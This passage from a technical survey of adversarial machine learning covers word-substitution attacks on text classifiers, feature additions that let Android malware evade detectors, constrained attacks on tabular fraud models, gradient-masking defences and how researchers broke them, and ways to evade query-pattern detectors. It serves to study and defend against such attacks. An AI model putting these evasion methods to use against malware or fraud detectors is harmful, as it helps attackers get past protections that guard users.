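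| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The particle swarm search keeps 60 altered texts and repeatedly mixes each with the best versions found so far. The success rates of the weakest and strongest searches differ by 17 percentage points with the embedding and 24 with HowNet. Switching from the embedding to HowNet raises the success rate by 42 to 60 points, depending on the search. If someone proposes a new search and loosens the replacement rules at the same time, most of the improvement may come from the rules.

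The value of ranking words is less clear. Jin and colleagues found it essential, because TextFooler reduced accuracy on the short film reviews to 11.5% with ranking but only to 68.3% when it changed randomly chosen words. Yoo and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model, texts and replacement rules, and found that ranking by deletion beat a random order by a median of only 1.7 points, although the largest gap was 19.6 points.

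The difference probably comes from how many words each test let the attack change. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words changed, so an attack that began with unimportant words could not compensate by changing more. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the rest of the text, in which case ranking mainly reduces the number of changes. On Yelp reviews where every method succeeded, using HowNet, random order changed 7.46% of the words, ranking by deletion 5.10% and beam search 2.42%. In Li and colleagues' test on MNLI, accuracy under attack was 7.9% with the most important words first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% with the least important first.

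An attack can rank words nearly as well without access to the gradient. In 12 of the 15 combinations, replacing each word with an unknown-word symbol and measuring the change in the score ranked words at least as well as using the length of the gradient. The length of the gradient does not reflect which replacements are available. HotFlip's formula does, but Yoo and colleagues did not test it as a way to choose replacements.

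They recommend ranking for long texts or small query limits, because the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of words, while beam search's grows with the square of that number. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two. The particle swarm needed about six times as many queries as beam search and raised success by an average of only 1.2%.

### Features that an attacker can only add

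In malware detection, the altered input also has to keep working. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, attacked neural networks trained on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Each app has 545,333 features, such as permissions, system calls and network addresses, each set to 1 if present in the app and 0 if not.

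With binary features, every change has size 1, so L0 and L1 both equal the number of changes, and L∞ is 1 for any perturbation, however many features it changes. Grosse and colleagues limited the attack to 20 changes. To avoid breaking the app, they only added features, and only those they could add with a line in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions.

Suppose the original toy classifier detects malware, with A meaning malicious, and an app has only the first feature. Then $s$ is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. Adding the second feature lowers $s$ to −0.6, and the app is classified as harmless. If the app instead starts with the first and third features, $s$ is 4.4, and the best addition, the second feature, lowers it only to 1.4. Then removing the first feature would lower $s$ to −2.6, but the app may need that feature to function.

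The attack adapts the saliency-map rule to these limits. At each step, it switches on the permitted feature with the largest derivative for the harmless class. Grosse and colleagues note that changing a feature from 0 to 1 can fail to have the predicted effect if the gradient changes along the way. The attack recomputes the gradient after each addition but never removes a feature that turned out to work against it, so each mistaken addition still counts toward the limit of 20.

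Across 35 trained networks, the attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malware that each network had detected. The paper's text gives the minimum as 50%, but its table contradicts this. The average number of additions ranged from 10.5 to 17.8, depending on the network.

### From features to a working program

Grosse and colleagues could choose manifest features freely because each one corresponds to a line in a file. Most program features are harder to control. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, where the classifier works, from the problem space, which contains the programs themselves. A program's features can be computed from the program, but there may be many programs with exactly the features an attacker wants, or none.

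They set out four kinds of constraint on an attack in the problem space:

- The attacker has only certain changes available, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The program must still do what it did before.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

By the last standard, Grosse and colleagues' attack is weak, because a defender could detect and remove permissions that the app never uses.

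Adding a feature may also require other code, which brings features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so an attacker who aims for $x+\delta$ ends up at $x+\delta+\eta$. In the toy example, suppose that any code with the second feature also has the fourth. Adding the second feature to the app with $s$ = 2.4 then gives a score of 2.4 − 3 + 1 = 0.4, so the classifier still detects the malware. Because $\eta$ isn't chosen using the gradient, the side effects can help or hurt the attack.

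They proved that if no perturbation works in the feature space under the constraints that apply there, no attack on the program can work either. A perturbation that works in the feature space guarantees a working attack on the program only if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of features. This is roughly true of an image's pixels but seldom of software.

Their own attack allows for side effects when it selects the perturbation. It takes pieces of code from harmless apps, records all the features of each piece, and discards pieces that look malicious overall. It then ranks the rest by how much they would lower the malware score, counting only features that the app does not already have. The attack adds pieces until the predicted score is low enough, builds the app and runs the classifier on the result. The classifiers were linear, so the predicted effect of each feature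 was exact, but the final check was still necessary because the recorded side effects were estimates.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, assuming that the attacker knows the classifier completely. They targeted the standard DREBIN classifier and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that evading it takes more changes. The attack evaded both with every app it managed to build, usually within minutes, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis software failed. The researchers designed the added code never to run, so that the apps would behave as before, but they checked only that the altered apps installed and started.

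### Rules in tabular data

A loan application or bank transaction is easier to edit than a program, but the edits must still follow rules. *FraudBench* (2026) lists four kinds: some features can't change, each value must be valid for its column, some features depend on others, and the whole record must be consistent. A perturbation that breaks any of these rules produces an invalid record, which should not count as a successful attack.

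One way to respect such rules is to include them in the loss. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes CAPGD, a version of projected gradient descent that turns each rule $\omega_i$ into a penalty with a slope. The attacker then tries to raise

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta,\,\omega_i)$$

For example, the rule that a customer can't have repaid more than they borrowed could become the penalty max(0, repaid − borrowed). The penalty is zero for a valid record and grows with the violation, so its gradient can guide the attack back towards valid values. The sensitivities that the attack uses then depend on the rules as well as the model.

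A stronger attack, CAA, combines CAPGD with MOEVA, a search with several goals, including a small perturbation. The search helps because gradients are a poor guide to features that take only a few separate values, and are no help with decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. The paper also includes a control that leaves the data unchanged, to separate errors caused by an attack from mistakes the model makes anyway.

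TabularBench, a general benchmark for deep learning on tabular data, provides the rules for each dataset and attacks that obey them. *FraudBench* argues that fraud detection needs further tests because fraud is rare, many systems in use are based on decision trees, and attackers differ in what they can change. It measures how conclusions about a model's robustness depend on these aspects of the test.

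In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), unmodified HopSkipJump, a label-only attack designed for images, produced records with invalid values and a very different distribution from the original data. A version with an extra step to enforce the rules for valid records kept them valid and took little more time.

The constrained Boundary Attack produced adversarial examples closer to the original records than the constrained HopSkipJump did, although HopSkipJump came closer on ImageNet photographs. This may be because HopSkipJump uses very short probes. If a feature can take only whole numbers or fixed categories, enforcing the constraints can cancel a short probe completely, so the probe gives no information about that feature.

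## Defences that spoil the sensitivity estimate

An attacker with wrong sensitivities will usually choose a poor perturbation, so many defences try to spoil the sensitivity estimate. Some make the model's gradients vanish or become misleading. Others leave the model unchanged and alter the answers it returns to queries. Both approaches can leave the decision boundary where it was, in which case the same adversarial examples still exist.

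### Defensive distillation

The paper that named the two steps also proposed a defence against the first of them. In defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues train a network twice, using a softmax with an extra constant $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature brings the scores closer together. The defender trains a first network at, say, $T = 30$ and records the scores it gives each training example. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce those scores at the same temperature, and sets $T$ back to 1 before using it.

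Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother. Distillation cut the success rate of the saliency-map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) gives an explanation less favourable to the defence. Dividing the logits by $T$ makes the scores more equal, so the network learns to produce logits roughly $T$ times as large. When the defender sets $T$ back to 1, the logits stay large, and the loss gradient for the top class often becomes too small to represent as a 32-bit number.

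In the toy classifier, training at $T = 100$ would multiply $s$ by about 100. At the usual starting point, this has the following effects:

| | Ordinary | Distilled at $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit $s$ | 0.40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity of class A's loss to $x_1$ (size) | 1.6 | $1.7\times10^{-15}$ |
| Sensitivity of class B's loss to $x_1$ (size) | 2.4 | 400 |
| Smallest successful L∞ perturbation | 0.04 | 0.04 |

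An attacker who tries to raise the loss of class A finds almost no gradient, and in single precision the gradient is zero. But the decision boundary has not moved, and the gradient of class B's loss is larger than before.

Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation by changing the loss to the difference of logits, which distillation enlarges. Their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks all succeeded on 100% of the images. They also showed that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network transferred to the distilled one. This transfer attack never uses the distilled network's gradients, so shrinking them can't stop it.

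Katzir and Elovici found that much simpler attacks also work, including the targeted form of the fast gradient sign method. They proved that distillation is effective against untargeted attacks but unsuitable against targeted ones. This seems to conflict with the original experiments, because the saliency-map attack is also targeted. The results differ because Papernot and colleagues differentiated the target's score, while the gradient sign method differentiates the logarithm of that score. A target with a score of $10^{-30}$ has derivatives of about that size. The saliency map multiplies two of them, and single precision rounds the product to zero. Taking the logarithm divides out the tiny score, leaving nearly the gradient of Carlini and Wagner's logit difference.

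Katzir and Elovici argue that blocking targeted attacks would leave a network unable to learn, because these attacks use the same gradients that training needs. This is a good argument against trying to remove the gradient. It doesn't show that targeted attacks must succeed, because an attacker with a perfect gradient still fails if the boundary is further away than the budget allows.

### Three ways to mask a gradient

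Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist close to the input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's developers had set for attackers. They also identified three causes of masking and a way to overcome each.

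**Shattered gradients** come from operations whose derivative does not exist or is wrong. Suppose a defender rounds every input of the toy classifier to the nearest 0.1. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so every sensitivity is zero. But an attacker who moves all four features by 0.06 in the usual directions still gets (0.44, 0.56, 0.44, 0.44), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4). At that point $s$ is −0.6 and the answer is B. Rounding raises the change needed in each feature only from 0.04 to just over 0.05.

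The repair is to run the model normally but use a differentiable stand-in for the awkward operation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. If a defence $g$ only cleans up the image, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest stand-in treats $g$ as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

For the toy classifier, this substitution restores the sensitivities (4, −3, 2, 1). On a real network the approximate gradients are less accurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The substitution should be used only in the gradient computation, because replacing the operation in the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker on one defence and useless on another.

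**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that change the input or the network at random. The repair, which one version of AutoAttack also uses, is to average the gradient over many random draws. This is known as expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

One defence resized each photograph at random and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger blank square. The defence's developers said it was computationally impossible to attack all of the about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Their own strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step, which reduced accuracy to zero. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat a different defence, which switched off parts of the network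 at random.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** often come from defences that repeatedly feed one network's output into another. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to rebuild the image one pixel at a time before classifying it. Backpropagation through these repetitions multiplies so many slopes that the result tends towards zero or infinity. One fix is reparameterisation, in which the attacker writes the input as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over $z$, which removes the repeated computation from the gradient.

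Reparameterisation worked less cleanly in practice than the other repairs. Athalye and colleagues tried it against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generator can produce, and found that the generator could produce adversarial examples. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, but the real one altered them, and some of the attacks failed. The team went back to using a differentiable stand-in, and that attack succeeded on 45% of the digits. They used a stand-in for PixelDefend too.

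These are some of the accuracies before and after the repairs:

| Defence | Data | Under its developers' attack | Under the repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel becomes a row of 0s and 1s) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding images from patches of clean ones, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
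| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

### Warning signs

A defender can check for masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should arouse suspicion:

- A single gradient step does better than many steps.
- An attack with less access, such as a transfer attack, does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs, as happened with the ballot classifiers.
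- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

All five signs indicate a bad attack, because a stronger or better-informed attacker should never do worse. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign when examples transferred from another model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

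Later researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its developers report that it shows none of the five signs.

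Popovic and colleagues tested weight noise as a defence on 100 ImageNet classes with an L∞ budget of 4/255. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training alone had 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adding noise to its weights raised this to 60.60%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise, so the whole gain had come from spoiling the attack's gradient estimates. They recommend adding gradient averaging to the checks for this problem, but don't claim that the expanded checks catch every case.

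### Reinforcement learning as a defence

The signs are still useful, as a claim from June 2026 shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by having the network guess a class, sometimes at random, and rewarding it for correct guesses. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training.

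The L2 budget was 7.0, which allows a typical change of 0.13 in every colour value and is seven times the L2 budget in the CIFAR-10 tests of Square Attack described earlier. An undefended network should have almost no accuracy left at that distance, so 56% accuracy without adversarial training is suspicious in itself, for much the same reason as an attack that fails with no limit on the perturbation.

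PGD examples transferred from the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%. PGD using the reinforcement-trained network's own gradients was far less effective, so it was failing to find adversarial examples that were plentiful within the budget.

AutoAttack supports the same conclusion. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the reinforcement-trained network at 16.71% and the ordinary one at 15.42%, so the advantage of 51 percentage points had shrunk to about one. After all the component attacks, the table gives 11.96% and 11.60%. The ordinary network did better here than under plain PGD, so the two tests probably used different budgets, but the comparison within each test is fair.

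Zou and colleagues report all of this themselves and conclude that the training disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them. They attribute the disruption to small gradients with unstable directions. During the attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the defended one. The direction seems to matter more than the size, since PGD under L2 takes steps of the same length regardless of gradient size. A negative similarity means that each step tends to partly undo the previous one, and steps of 0.3 may have been too long. Auto-PGD uses the same cross-entropy gradient but shortens its steps when progress stalls. If that explains its success, the gradients were still informative and PGD failed at perturbation selection.

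A network trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training kept 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 30.88% against transferred examples, compared with 24.87% and 9.53% for adversarial training alone. Gradient masking can't easily explain the gain against transferred examples, because those examples did not depend on the defended network's gradients. But reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the data and ordinary training for 100, so the type of training may not be the only cause. The combined network also kept 48.63% accuracy under direct PGD, well above its accuracy against transferred examples, so some masking remains.

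### Adding noise to the answers

A defender who reveals only the model's scores has an easier task than one whose model is public. The attacker has to estimate sensitivity from differences between scores, and the defender can make those differences unreliable without damaging the gradient itself.

The simplest defence adds a little random noise to each input before classifying it. If the noise on each feature of the toy classifier has a standard deviation of 0.01, then $s$ varies by about 0.055 from query to query. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 changes $s$ by only 0.04, which is too little to distinguish from the noise with a single pair of queries. The attacker would have to repeat the pair about 60 times to reduce the random error in the measured difference to 0.01. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 changes $s$ by 0.4, which is large enough to detect with a single pair. Input noise should therefore hinder attacks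 with small probes more than searches with large moves.

Random logit scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for every query. With factors between 0.5 and 10, the toy classifier's score for A at the starting point could range from 0.55 to 0.98. A move that lowers $s$ from 0.40 to 0.36 will appear to raise the score if the second factor is more than about 11% larger than the first. Scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

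In principle, an attacker who sees at least three scores can cancel the random factor by dividing one difference of log-scores by another, much as the DLR loss does with logits. Small scores that round to zero would make this harder.

A defence called AAA (adversarial attack on attackers) alters the scores without randomness. It makes the loss the attacker sees rise and fall like a sine wave as the true loss changes, so in some places progress appears to raise the loss. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it with the Pendulum attack, which switches between minimizing and maximizing the loss whenever it has made no progress for a set number of rounds. This lets it climb out of each false minimum and descend the other side of the next peak. They report that this improved success rates by more than 35%. An earlier version of AAA reversed the slope everywhere, so an attacker could beat it by always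 moving in the opposite direction.

### Scores that point the wrong way

In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues proposed a more deliberate distortion, the gradient confusion defence. Let $f$ be the gap between the model's top two scores, which the attacker wants to close, and $\tilde f$ the gap between the top two scores that the service returns. For each query, the defender looks for returned scores that solve

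$$\min\; \nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f$$

while keeping the top class the same and changing the scores by a total of at most 0.5. A negative product would send the attacker away from the boundary. The defender uses the model's real Jacobian to find these scores and so carries out exact sensitivity estimation on every query. This adds about 15% to the running time.

The same study compared several defences on the ResNet-18 whose undefended results appeared earlier. These are the success rates of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries:

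| Defence | Bandit, L∞ | Square, L∞ | Square, L2 | BruSLeAttack, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.03% | 99.38% | 87.76% | 79.78% |
| Input noise | 41.47% | 80.52% | 24.92% | 82.90% |
| Noise on the logits | 47.70% | 64.09% | 20.98% | 68.60% |
| Random logit scaling | 25.11% | 47.31% | 12.76% | 51.77% |
| AAA | 38.08% | 43.41% | 9.77% | 66.78% |
| Gradient confusion | 28.12% | 30.71% | 4.15% | 38.59% |

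Input noise behaves as the toy example suggests. It more than halved the success of Bandit, which relies on small probes, but had much less effect on Square Attack under L∞ and none on BruSLeAttack, which replaces whole pixels. It also reduced the model's accuracy by 1%.

Gradient confusion has the lowest figure in three of these four columns. Under L2, the few Square attacks that succeeded took an average of 21 queries, compared with 466 without a defence. Attacks on the defended model evidently either succeeded almost immediately or, in most cases, failed. But the paper's conclusion that gradient confusion lowers success rates more consistently than other defences is too strong, because on an ImageNet vision transformer, Square Attack under L∞ succeeded on 33.83% of images with gradient confusion and 26.74% with AAA.

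Why the defence works so well is less clear than the paper suggests. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the returned scores as Square Attack ran on ten CIFAR-10 images. The angle averaged about 25° to 28° for this defence, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. By the cosine rule for transfer attacks, a step 27° from the true gradient still achieves 89% of the maximum gain under L2. They also proved a lower limit on how often a random search wrongly accepts or rejects a proposed move, and for very small steps at that angle the limit is only 15%. Errors can build up over many rounds, but neither the 11% loss in gain nor the 15% minimum error rate seems large enough to explain a fall from 87.76% to 4.15%.

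Part of the answer may be that the calculation is approximate, because it assumes that the altered logits change with the input in the same way as the real ones. But the defender solves a new optimisation problem for every query, so the returned scores could jump between neighbouring inputs, and the calculated angle would not include those jumps.

The distortion also affects honest users. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the scores added up to 0.58 on average and 1.25 at most, although the nominal limit was 0.5. Later adjustments to make the scores add up to 1 and preserve the label may account for the excess. A total change of 0.58 could turn a confidence of 0.90 into 0.61, which matters to anyone who uses the score to decide when to trust the model. Input noise changed the scores by 0.11 on average.

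### Testing altered scores against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. Javeri and colleagues modified Square Attack in two ways, by averaging ten answers to each query and by using the Pendulum method, and tested both on 1,000 ImageNet images with the vision transformer:

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
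| AAA | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

Gradient confusion performs best, but neither attack was designed for it. Averaging helps against random answers, whereas gradient confusion always gives the same answer to the same input, so nine of every ten queries are wasted. Pendulum exploits the regular waves that AAA creates. If these tests used L∞, both modified attacks did worse against gradient confusion than plain Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.83% of images. All the results come from the defence's developers, one of whom also worked on random logit scaling. An independent attack built for gradient confusion would be a much better test.

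An attacker's simpler response is to switch to a method that ignores the scores. Gradient confusion and random logit scaling both preserve the top label, so a label-only attacker receives the same answers with or without the defence. Dashtbani and colleagues say their defence does not work against such attacks. They consider score-based attacks the greater danger because label-only ones need thousands of queries, but DPAttack succeeded 97.5% of the time on an undefended ResNet-50 with at most 1,000 queries. Gradient confusion held Bandit to 35.65% on the same type of network with the same L∞ budget and query limit. Altered scores still make targeted attacks harder, because reaching a chosen class from labels alone takes far more queries.

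### Detecting related queries

A service can look for the pattern of an attack in the queries it receives instead of changing its answers. To estimate a sensitivity, an attacker has to compare the model's answers to very similar inputs, and ordinary users rarely send hundreds of nearly identical images. Detectors such as Blacklight keep a compressed record of earlier queries and flag a new one that matches them too closely. This works against both score-based and label-only attacks, because both send many variations of one image.

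Published methods for evading these detectors make the queries look less alike. An attacker can add noise, shift or crop each picture at random, or take longer steps, and can learn from rejected queries how different the next one has to be. These changes make the sensitivity estimates less accurate, so in theory they should slow the attack. In practice they can slow it only slightly or even speed it up, as happened when DPAttack evaded Blacklight. The defender can respond by flagging looser matches, but will then also flag more honest users, such as someone who submits successive frames of a video. These detectors cannot recognise a transfer attack that sends a single finished image.

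### Changing the sensitivity itself

Adversarial training takes the opposite approach. It leaves the attacker's estimate accurate and tries to make the model less sensitive. In the version by Madry and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues examined, the defender chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

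During training, the defender runs both steps of the attack on each example, using PGD to approximate the inner maximum. The defender then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed example.

Training on the worst case penalises the scaling that distillation produces. In the toy classifier, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, the worst case for $s$ is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Multiplying the whole formula by 100, as distillation does, turns this into −10 and makes the loss much larger. The model can lower the loss only by reducing its weights relative to $s$, which moves the boundary further away.

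Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, their strongest attacks reduced the defended model's accuracy to 47%, and they could not disprove the developers' claims about the defence. Adversarial training also helps against attacks that don't compute gradients. DPAttack, for example, succeeded about half as often against an adversarially trained ImageNet model as against the ordinary ResNet-50.

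Training against L∞ perturbations gives only limited protection under other norms and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The ResNet-50 that Popovic and colleagues trained without noise classified 82.90% of clean images correctly with a training budget of 2/255, and 78.12% with a budget of 4/255.

Adversarial training also depends on the attack used to approximate the inner maximum. If that attack is weak, the model can lower its training loss by making the attack fail instead of moving the decision boundary. The thermometer encoding model was trained against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding. Under the repaired attack, the model's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than that of adversarial training without the encoding.
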